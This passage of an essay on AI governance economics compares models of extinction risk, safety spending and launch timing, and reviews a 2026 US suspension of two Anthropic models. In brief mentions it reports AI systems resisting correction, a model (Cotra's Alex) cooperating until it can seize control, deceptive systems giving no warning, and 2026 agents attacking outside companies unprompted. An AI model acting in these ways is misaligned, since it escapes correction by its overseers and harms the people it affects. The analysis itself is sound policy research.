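which grows with *r*. Let *f* be 0.1 and *s* be 0.1%. The gain is two centuries if the risk now is 2%, and 20 centuries if it is 20%. If the risk never fell, it would be a tenth of a century in both cases. A pessimist about this century can therefore expect large gains from reducing risk, but needs to be an optimist about later ones.

The danger also has to pass soon. The table shows the gain, in centuries, from removing a tenth of this century's risk if the perilous period lasts longer before the risk falls to 0.1%.

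| Length of the perilous period | Risk of 2% per century | Risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 centuries | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 centuries | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the perilous period lasts more than about 12 centuries, a reduction in risk is worth more in the safer world, because humanity would almost certainly not survive that long at a 20% risk per century. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The person who faces this risk for a weekend should spend heavily on surviving it, while the person who faces it for a year would do better to enjoy the days that remain.

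The later risk *s* includes dangers from every source. Suppose AI poses a 20% risk of extinction this century and none afterwards, but wars and engineered pandemics continue to pose a 2% risk per century. Removing a tenth of the AI risk then gains one century, not 20. Ignoring this background risk is one of the errors that Thorstad (2023) describes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

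### Would AI end the danger or prolong it?

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. People usually think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. He considers three reasons the risk might fall and finds each too weak. Humanity might grow wiser and more united, but several countries have at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would give such a country at most twenty times as many people to protect. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but safety technology can be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Settling other planets would protect against natural disasters, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

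A footnote sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is the most important possibility for AI governance. Advanced AI might bring civilisation under a single authority that could stop anybody from building a doomsday weapon. It might also design vaccines, help enforce nuclear disarmament or make it practical to live on several planets.

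Advanced AI could equally prolong the danger by designing new pathogens or making nuclear escalation more likely. If AI systems keep building more powerful successors, each successor might have different goals, and developers (or the AI systems themselves) might have to solve alignment again. If the single authority were a tyranny, it might make extinction very unlikely while greatly reducing the value of each century.

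So a low risk of takeover during the transition doesn't imply a low risk afterwards. An agreement that prevents one disaster and then lapses doesn't change *s*, but lasting institutions for monitoring dangerous technology might reduce it.

### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad also posted the argument on a forum, as *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. One commenter thought it absurd to assume a constant risk, because even at 0.01% per century, humanity would have practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. The commenter argued that engineers routinely make aircraft and computers thousands of times more reliable, and that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to break than an aeroplane. Thorstad answered that, in most models, lasting survival requires the risk to keep falling fast enough. He accepted that this could happen, but asked what would cause it.

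Another commenter argued that a time of perils isn't an especially surprising hypothesis. Humanity has survived for thousands of centuries, so the risk must have been low for most of that time. If it is high now, it has already risen, and it could fall back, as a patient's risk of dying falls after an infection. Others replied that the risk could oscillate, wander at random or keep rising with technology. The commenter admitted overlooking oscillation but still saw no basis for being nearly certain that the risk will stay high.

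Thorstad's conclusion depends on near-certainty that risk will not fall to a very low level. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, suggests an admittedly subjective 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it never falls. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then gains about 2.1 centuries if the risk is 20%, and 0.3 if it is 2%. So a 10% chance is enough to make the same proportional cut about seven times as valuable in the more dangerous world.

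Thorstad has replied that supporters of longtermism keep making concessions of this kind. If doubts about the time of perils make their estimates a thousand or more times smaller, those estimates can withstand fewer other doubts. He adds that it matters which version of the hypothesis gets the small probability. Both points are fair and weaken the case for astronomical value. They are much weaker evidence that pessimism has no effect on the gain, because in this example the doubt reduces the estimate only by a factor of ten.

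Another objection from the forum is that reaching even the next century would matter a great deal if civilisation could soon support far more people, or far better lives. Suppose every century after this one is worth 1,000 times as much as this one. If the risk per century is constant, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains about 80v when that risk is 20% and 98v when it is 2%. The gain is therefore large even without a time of perils, and slightly larger in the safer world.

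### The risk worth taking for faster growth

Economists usually discount the future, which makes the distant centuries in Thorstad's model almost irrelevant. At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare a hundred years from now counts for about 5% as much as welfare today. The question becomes whether faster growth is worth a risk of extinction, and Growiec and Prettner (2026) examine it in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they first circulated in 2025. ("p(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.)

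Growiec and Prettner consider *transformative AI*, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. If nobody builds it, or if people stay in charge of it, AI causes no extinction, but slow human decisions hold the economy back. Explosive growth requires AI systems to make the main decisions, with people unable to interfere. The two economists call this a takeover even when the result is good.

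Let *p₁* be the chance that transformative AI arrives, *p₂* the chance that it then takes charge, *p₃* the chance that it is misaligned, and *p₄* the chance that an initially aligned system won't accept correction when circumstances change. Then

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2\left[p_3 + (1-p_3)\,p_4\right]$$

If all four are 50%, the result is 19%. Very different views can give similar totals. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive but thinks it has only a 30% chance of taking charge could reach 20%.

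To compare these futures, Growiec and Prettner add up people's utility from consumption over time:

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,M(t)\,\frac{C(t)^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}\;dt$$

Here *ρ* is the discount rate, *M(t)* is the chance that humanity is still alive at time *t*, and *C(t)* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to live. *θ* measures both risk aversion and how quickly extra consumption loses value. If *θ* is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. If *θ* is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so no amount of wealth can compensate for a large chance of losing everything.

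Without AI in charge, the economy grows at 1.75% a year. The table uses a 3% discount rate and shows the largest risk of immediate extinction that people should accept in return for much faster growth.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0009% | 0.0012% |

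Growiec and Prettner prefer a *θ* of 1.5, at which they would develop the technology only if the risk were below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, they would develop it only if extinction came at least 196 years later. If the danger kept growing with consumption, they would never develop it.

The 0.28% depends heavily on a choice of scale. The economists' results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. With a *θ* of 1.5, people would already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so even limitless growth would add almost nothing. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum, the same formula would allow a risk of about 9%. The model also doesn't include a future in which people stay in charge *and* the economy grows quickly. If good governance could achieve that, people would have less reason to accept any risk.

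Slides by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, Jones (2025), summarise similar results from an earlier paper. With growth of 10% a year, someone with a *θ* of 1 would accept a one-time extinction risk of 33%, and someone with a *θ* of 2 or 3 would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even a *θ* of 3 would justify a risk of about 25%, because for an individual, dying of cancer is as bad as dying because of AI. (This is also why delaying AI has a cost.)

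These thresholds vary so much with risk aversion that it matters who decides. Growiec and Prettner note that a few company heads and political leaders, who may be exceptionally tolerant of risk, will probably make the choice for everyone. On their figures, a leader with a *θ* of 1 would accept a 40% chance of extinction on behalf of people who would refuse a 1% chance. Governance that gives those people a say could be valuable even if it didn't make AI safer.

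If AI development can't be stopped, people might still pay to make it safe. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption people in a safe, booming world would have to give up, every year forever, to be as badly off as if they had faced the risk. They calculate this only for a *θ* of 1, because more cautious people would give up almost everything. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, eliminating a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption. Eliminating both a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk that an uncorrectable system causes extinction 50 years later is worth 25%.

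The sacrifices are smaller than they sound. When consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up 87.5% of it puts people about seven years behind where they would otherwise be, and giving up 25% puts them about one year behind.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Their calculation only partly supports this, because it gives the most that people should pay to remove the risk entirely, and the right amount to spend would be zero if money could not reduce the risk at all.

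### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts a dollar value on reducing the risk of death. US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a precedent, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

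His model describes a typical person who spends part of their income on safety for ten years, faces a single risk of extinction at the end, and enjoys the rest of their life if they survive. This person is selfish and gives future generations no value. If *δ₀* is the risk without any spending, then spending a total of *X* years' worth of GDP reduces it to

$$\delta(X) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^X\right]$$

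where *φ* is the share of the risk that money can remove at all, and *ξ* is the share of *that* which one full year of GDP would remove. Jones sets both to 50% and the initial risk to 1%. So devoting the whole economy to safety for a year would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of money could take it below 0.5%.

Even so, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

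| Change from the main case | Best annual spending, share of GDP | Risk before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 1% to 0.67% |
| Initial risk twice as high | 23.2% | 2% to 1.20% |
| Initial risk half as high | 8.3% | 0.5% to 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 1% to 0.93% |
| A year of GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 1% to 0.93% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 1% to 0.56% |

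In the model's main case, people spend more than one and a half times annual GDP to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. When the initial risk is half as high, they still spend 8.3% of GDP a year to reduce it by about a tenth of a point.

In Jones's model, the best level of spending is zero if the risk is small enough or if spending reduces it too little. With the other assumptions unchanged, this happens when the initial risk is below a cut-off of just under a quarter of 1%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with initial risks between 0 and 2% and widely varying assumptions about everything else. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

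A government has to choose one budget without knowing which simulation resembles the real world, and the best choice may differ from that average, which is taken over the budgets that would be best if it knew. More importantly, nobody knows whether the next hundred billion dollars would buy reliable alignment methods or mostly raise researchers' salaries. Jones has no data on what safety spending achieves, so he assumes values for *φ* and *ξ*, and the recommended spending changes a lot when he varies them.

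Some of the most useful governance may cost very little money. A law that makes companies report dangerous incidents needs a small office, and its main drawbacks are delay and inconvenience. Jones observes that AI companies impose huge risks on others, so the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Small gains in a smooth transition

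A transition with a 5% risk of catastrophe would count as smooth, but it would be far more dangerous than Jones's main case. Cutting that risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is worth $50,000 to each American at the government's usual value of life, or about $17 trillion for the whole population. This figure leaves out people in other countries and people not yet born.

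The same arithmetic gives a minimum standard for a single project. Counting only the benefits to Americans, a $100 million governance programme would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 34 million chance of preventing human extinction. The illustration based on Christiano's estimates gave one year of work a 1 in 200,000 chance, which would be worth $17 billion. Even if that estimate were 10,000 times too optimistic, the year's work would be worth $1.7 million, more than most researchers cost. But such tiny probabilities are impossible to check, and a programme could just as easily have a tiny chance of making things worse. Meeting this standard is therefore a reason to look closely at a programme's likely effects, but it is far from enough to show that the programme is the best use of the money.

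People who agree that the transition will probably go well can still disagree about whether it is safe enough to begin. A 5% risk is about 18 times the 0.28% that Growiec and Prettner would accept in their preferred case, but it would be acceptable with a *θ* of 1 or a less extreme scale for consumption.

In Thorstad's model, a smooth transition also makes it more valuable to reduce later dangers. Suppose the risk in every later century is 0.2%, and lasting institutions could halve it. This would gain 490 centuries if the risk this century is 2%, but only 400 if it is 20%, because humanity would be less likely to survive to benefit. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would gain one century if that risk is 2% and ten if it is 20%. But the institutions would have to work for hundreds of centuries, and Thorstad doubts that anything founded today will last that long. An optimist about the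 transition would have to argue that advanced AI makes it possible for institutions to last, and that the ones that do would be good.

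## When governance costs more than it gains

A governance measure can make AI safer and still do more harm than good. The most obvious harm is delay, because if AI is going to cure diseases, people will die waiting for cures that could have come sooner. A rule can also lock in a bad approach, since legislators often don't update laws when the technology changes. Enforcement can concentrate power, because a government able to shut down any AI project could use the same surveillance and legal authority against its opponents. Effort spent on one measure also isn't available for a better one. For example, compliance paperwork can take up time that safety researchers would otherwise spend looking for deceptive models.

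In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might make a sudden and dangerous leap once the pause ended.

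### The same cost in a smooth and a rough transition

Suppose again that a measure removes a tenth of the risk of catastrophe and that flourishing, *F*, is 50%. The measure raises the value of the future by 0.25 points if the default risk is 5%, as in the smooth transition, and by 3 points if it is 60%, as in the rough one. Suppose it also has side effects that lower that value by one point in either case. The net effect is then a loss of 0.75 points in the smooth transition and a gain of 2 points in the rough one, and the measure breaks even at a default risk of 20%. Someone who thinks 5% and 60% are equally likely should still support it, because the average gain is about 0.6 points.

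Some harms matter only if humanity survives. If the measure permanently damages politics and lowers *F* from 50% to 49%, it loses about 0.7 points in the smooth transition and gains about 2.5 in the rough one. The break-even risk falls to 17%.

If effort instead multiplies the odds of survival by a fixed factor, a one-point cost can outweigh the gain when the default risk is either very low or very high. Effort that raises the chance of survival from 40% to 46% would add only about one percentage point at a default risk of 5%, and 1.3 at a risk of 95%. With *F* at 50%, both gains are worth less than a full point. An extreme pessimist can therefore have the same reason as an optimist to reject a measure whose cost is high and whose effect on the odds is modest.

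### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom helped found longtermism, but his 2026 paper considers only the interests of people now alive. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for them either. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. An aligned superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

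$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

so people should accept any risk below about 97%. This depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33%.

Waiting may be better than either launching now or never launching, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m₁* the rate afterwards (1/1400), and *k* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Under these assumptions, people live longest on average if they launch when the risk has fallen to

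$$P^{*}=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}$$

When the risk is below *P\**, the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the extra safety. *P\** is about 19% if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and about 3% if it removes 50%. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
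|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Long waits make sense only if the initial risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor useless. Very fast research would require only a short wait, and waiting for useless research would not reduce the risk.

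The model also covers a law that delays launch by one year, assuming safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. The delay adds about 52 years to the average person's life expectancy if the initial risk is 50%, but subtracts about 25 years if it is 5%. The break-even risk is close to 20%, so the delay would shorten life expectancy at the 10% risk Shah estimated in 2019.

Other assumptions change the waiting times. With a discount rate of 3% a year and no safety progress, the best choice at a 50% risk is never to launch, but launching at once becomes best if life after launch is also twice as good as life now. Bostrom allows for some aversion to gambling with one's life, but far less than Growiec and Prettner assume for consumption in their preferred case, where people refuse any extinction risk above 0.28%. Someone old or seriously ill gains less from waiting than a healthy 20-year-old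 does.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. The best pause is about four months if the initial risk is 5%, and 16 months if it is 20% or 50%. If researchers can also test the system, a fixed pause is worse than launching early when tests go well and waiting longer when they don't. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a rule that slows early research may do harm, but the power to delay deployment once the system exists is valuable.

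### Adding future generations

When individuals die of old age, humanity continues, so future generations lose much less from a delay than people alive today do. A delay harms them mainly by giving something other than AI more time to destroy civilisation. If the chance of that is *μ* a year, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to *μ/(μ + k)*.

Suppose *μ* is 0.1%, AI risk starts at 20%, and safety work removes 10% of it a year. Waiting 29 years would then maximise civilisation's chance of survival, while the best wait for people now alive would be eight months. Whether a delay is beneficial at all can also depend on whose interests count. At an initial risk of 5%, a one-year delay would shorten the average living person's life expectancy by 25 years but raise civilisation's chance of survival by about 0.4 percentage points.

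Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, studied the same trade-off between AI risk and the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also concluded that selfish decision-makers should accept larger risks than that. Giving them better safety techniques may therefore not always make the world safer, because they might use the techniques to launch earlier.

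Bostrom left future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this choice lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste while denying that he recommends it. Häggström also thinks most people would turn down living to 1,000 if it came with a 20% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, or even 1%. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

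In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as a happy life for their children or the world's survival. Another critic observed that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the perspective as a complete ethics, but thinks it deserves some weight. He added that people who care about their children also care about their parents, who have less time to wait. A defender noted that most people don't give the distant future much priority, in surveys or in ordinary behaviour.

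The critics are right that the paper can't settle when to build superintelligence, but it does show that delay has a serious downside, which advocates of a halt need to weigh against the benefits of halting. However, some of the medical benefits expected from superintelligence may not require it. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt would allow narrow AI for medicine, and if that alone greatly reduced death rates, Bostrom's model would also favour longer waits.

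### Ball's case that most regulation is premature

Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in December 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90% and said that governing it would be like writing a new constitution. He still thinks most proposals to regulate AI are premature.

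He considers a sudden AI takeover unlikely. Even a very clever AI system needs access to the physical world, and organisations replace equipment slowly. Some American nuclear submarines, for example, won't retire until the 2050s. When AI automates AI research, he expects shortages of computing power and diminishing returns to slow the research down. He also argues that an AI seeking power would do better by running a business than by starting a war, because violence is wasteful and intelligent agents tend to look for deals that benefit both sides.

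The argument about business is weak, because creating wealth for people is a good strategy only while an AI needs their cooperation. In Cotra's story, Alex cooperates until it can take control. Ball also guessed that somebody would have to create a rogue AI on purpose. The break-ins of 2026 count against this, since nobody told those agents to attack outside companies, although the agents came nowhere near controlling the physical world.

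Ball's strongest argument is against regulating too early. He doesn't know how future AI systems will learn new skills on the job. They might keep a very long record of what they have seen, which would change little for regulators. Or they might permanently update themselves as they work, so that the system a regulator approved is no longer the one in use. A law written for one kind of system might fit the other badly. Ball also doesn't want to ban openly released models before finding out whether they would stop a few companies from becoming too powerful or prove too dangerous to allow.

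He also worries about regulators. As AI threatens more jobs, teachers, actors and therapists will ask the government for protection, and a powerful AI safety agency would be an obvious way to provide it. Nevada and Illinois have already passed laws that stop chatbots from providing mental health services. An agency created to prevent catastrophes could end up deciding who may use AI in a classroom.

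He therefore prefers measures that are useful in many futures. He thinks companies should publish how they test for serious risks and how they want their models to behave, and the law should protect employees who report problems. Lawsuits can make companies pay for harm. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Many laws now apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, often 10²⁶ operations, and Ball expects such thresholds to become outdated. A rule about a company can stay in force as its models change, and can cover what it does with a model before release.

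Ball suggests closer oversight by private supervisors, which the government would license and occasionally audit. Like a bank examiner, a supervisor could tell a company that a practice looked dangerous even if it was legal, then check again six months later. Ball said he was only about 65 to 70% happy with the idea. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's "Private AI Governance"*, likes it too, but thinks it depends on market incentives, which would be weaker if governments moved AI development into secret projects. Lawfare reported in 2026 that the US executive branch was considering a related body whose rules would bind every leading developer. Critics fear that the industry would capture this body or that its rules would stifle companies.

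### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that policymakers should concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating power. That harm would occur even if the transition would have gone smoothly without the measures.

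Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises four recommended kinds of resilience measure. One protects democratic institutions and civil society, another builds the technical and political capacity for defence, and a third helps whatever happens with AI. The remaining kind assumes that AI stays under human control, so it would be of little use in a takeover.

Replying to a critic in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is harder than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep restrictions working, governments would have to control more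 and more of what people may publish and build. Even then, a single discovery that made training cheaper could make the restrictions ineffective.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. Free tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. When the US government tried to restrict encryption, it was holding back a technology that online banking and shopping later depended on. To guard against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

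In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, since AI-assisted attacks could badly harm schools, hospitals and power grids. They also concede that restricting access may help briefly. But resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, which the US government does poorly. They warn that if the government doesn't improve, it may have to fall back on drastic measures that work less well.

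These concessions narrow the disagreement. A three-month restriction is worth a lot if hospitals use the time to fix their systems, but almost nothing otherwise. So it may be best to combine restriction with resilience, because the value of each depends on the other.

The approach is much less convincing for AI takeover. Hospitals can restore their computers after an attack, but nobody can recover from a permanent loss of control. *AI is not normal technology* also objects that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will remain like earlier technologies. (It still agrees with some of their policies, because it argues that if AI is abnormal, falling behind on defence is even more dangerous.)

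### Waiting works only if the warning comes in time

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin put two arguments for acting early to Ball: governments that wait until a danger is obvious may not have time to create the rules and institutions to deal with it, and acting early would let them learn from mistakes while the stakes are low. Ball answered that democratic governments are meant to react to problems rather than anticipate them.

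Whether to act now or wait for a warning depends on how likely a timely warning is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. Acting now loses one point either way and gains 30 points if the danger is real, so it is worth 5 points on average. A government that waits acts only if the danger is real and the warning arrives in time, for a net gain of 29 points. Waiting is therefore better only if a real danger has at least an 86% chance of giving timely warning. If the possible gain is 6 points instead of 30, that threshold falls to 20%. It can therefore make sense to wait for evidence about moderate harms and still act early against a catastrophe.

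Ball's own change of mind gives a rough idea of how long a response takes. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, which convinced him that dangerous abilities might arrive soon. The following year he supported SB 53, a milder successor. That delay was acceptable because nothing terrible happened in the meantime, but a year could be too long in a very fast transition, and a deceptive AI system might give no clear warning.

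Ball accepts that some dangers justify early action. Governments are right to replace today's encryption before quantum computers can break it, because they know what the threat is and how to counter it. He thinks parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity are similar. For vaguer dangers, a government can hire experts, require companies to report what they find and decide who would have the authority to act. These steps cost little if the danger never appears, and they help the government make better use of a warning that comes late.

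### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Both models became available again on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

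Fable was a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Tsai (2026), in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*, quotes David Sacks, who had recently left his job as White House AI adviser, arguing that if the safeguards failed, the wrong people would get Mythos's hacking abilities. Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)* relays second-hand reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned officials about what Amazon researchers obtained from Fable. There was also a legal case for the order. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, notes that export controls have always covered software, and considers a leading AI model just the sort of technology they exist for.

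The clearest cost was that customers everywhere lost both models for 19 days, whether they were using them for cyberattacks, cyberdefense or something unrelated. The way the government acted also had costs. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* (2026) reports that Anthropic received only verbal notice, with no chance to fix the problem and no formal findings to contest, though accounts differ on whether there was a written order. Two days later AI Village's security researchers, who describe their position in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), joined an open letter asking for a more transparent process.

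Some of the damage may last longer. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners later in June, under pressure from the administration. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing new models in August but didn't publish it. Companies therefore can't be sure what would get their next model approved.

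On the other hand, the order may have prevented a serious cyberattack, or given Anthropic and its customers time to improve their defences. It also showed that the US government can get a leading model off the market within hours, which is useful evidence for anyone who wants an off switch. But it worked on only one company, which was domestic and cooperative, and it didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training new ones. The order targeted misuse and did little to prevent AI takeover.

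Nobody can know whether an attacker would have used the models during those 19 days. At a cost of $1 billion, the withdrawal would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. But neither the cost nor the change in risk is public. The government's motive is also in dispute. It had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, and Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that some observers suspected it acted out of pique rather than concern for security.

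The order has all three features that Narayanan and Kapoor use to identify extraordinary interventions. It was based mainly on expected harm, restricted a company rather than the attackers, and bypassed the normal rulemaking process. Narayanan and Kapoor would require strong evidence for such a step, but the government published very little.

Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had overreacted, according to PYMNTS. He said officials had dismissed the risks and so had neither done the preparatory work nor hired the experts they needed, which left them with an "almost vibes-based system". If he is right, much of the harm came from a lack of preparation. With expert testers, published criteria and a way to appeal, the government might have gotten the safeguards fixed without cutting off every customer.

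## Forethought's estimates: preventing takeover or improving what follows

A government with expert testers and clear rules might prevent every AI catastrophe, but the future could still turn out much worse than it needed to. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that we should expect this outcome if the transition goes smoothly. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilisation will on average achieve less than a tenth of the value it could have. If he is right, people who expect humanity to survive have a reason to change the focus of AI governance, but little reason to abandon it.

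### A shortfall 36 times as large

If survival, *S*, is 80% and flourishing, *F*, is 10% of the best feasible future, then the value of the future, roughly the product of the two, is 8%. Eliminating all risk of extinction and takeover would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Doing both would add 18 points beyond the sum of these gains. Raising *F* from 10% to just 12.5% would gain the same 2 points as eliminating all risk of extinction and takeover.

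In general, the ratio of the two shortfalls is

$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)} = \frac{S/(1-S)}{F/(1-F)}$$

This is the odds of survival divided by the odds of flourishing. With MacAskill's numbers, it is 4 divided by one ninth. The first four rows of the table use Forethought's examples, and the last two add more pessimistic views of survival.

| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from ending all catastrophic risk | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
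|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90 points | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 40% | 50% | 30 points | 20 points | 0.67 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 points | 9 points | 1 |

Flourishing has the larger shortfall whenever *S* is higher than *F*. Someone who is as pessimistic as MIRI about survival but agrees with MacAskill about flourishing should think the two shortfalls are equally large.

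The figure of 36 compares solving each problem completely, or cutting each shortfall by the same proportion. It overstates the advantage of working on flourishing if effort works by shifting log-odds. Suppose, for simplicity, that a surviving future is either the best feasible or worthless, so that *F* is a 10% chance of the best. Raising the log-odds of flourishing by α then gains α·S·F(1−F), while raising the log-odds of survival by α gains α·F·S(1−S). The ratio of the first gain to the second is (1−F)/(1−S), or 4.5. Moorhouse thinks uncertainty about the true chances lowers the movability of flourishing by roughly 60% and that of survival by much less, which would cut the ratio to a little over 2. So even if flourishing were a problem 36 times as large and just as easy to shift, the same shift could gain only about twice as much.

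### Why a surviving civilisation might waste its potential

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the low figure for flourishing in an essay from MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free lives, on Earth or beyond. War has ended, science advances safely and animals hardly suffer. They think such a world could have lost most of its possible value through a single mistake that its inhabitants never notice, even though many people would call it close to ideal.

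People have made mistakes of this kind before. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Today tens of billions of farm animals live in misery each year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. Religious conservatives and environmentalists would often agree that a catastrophe is happening now, though each group would name a different one.

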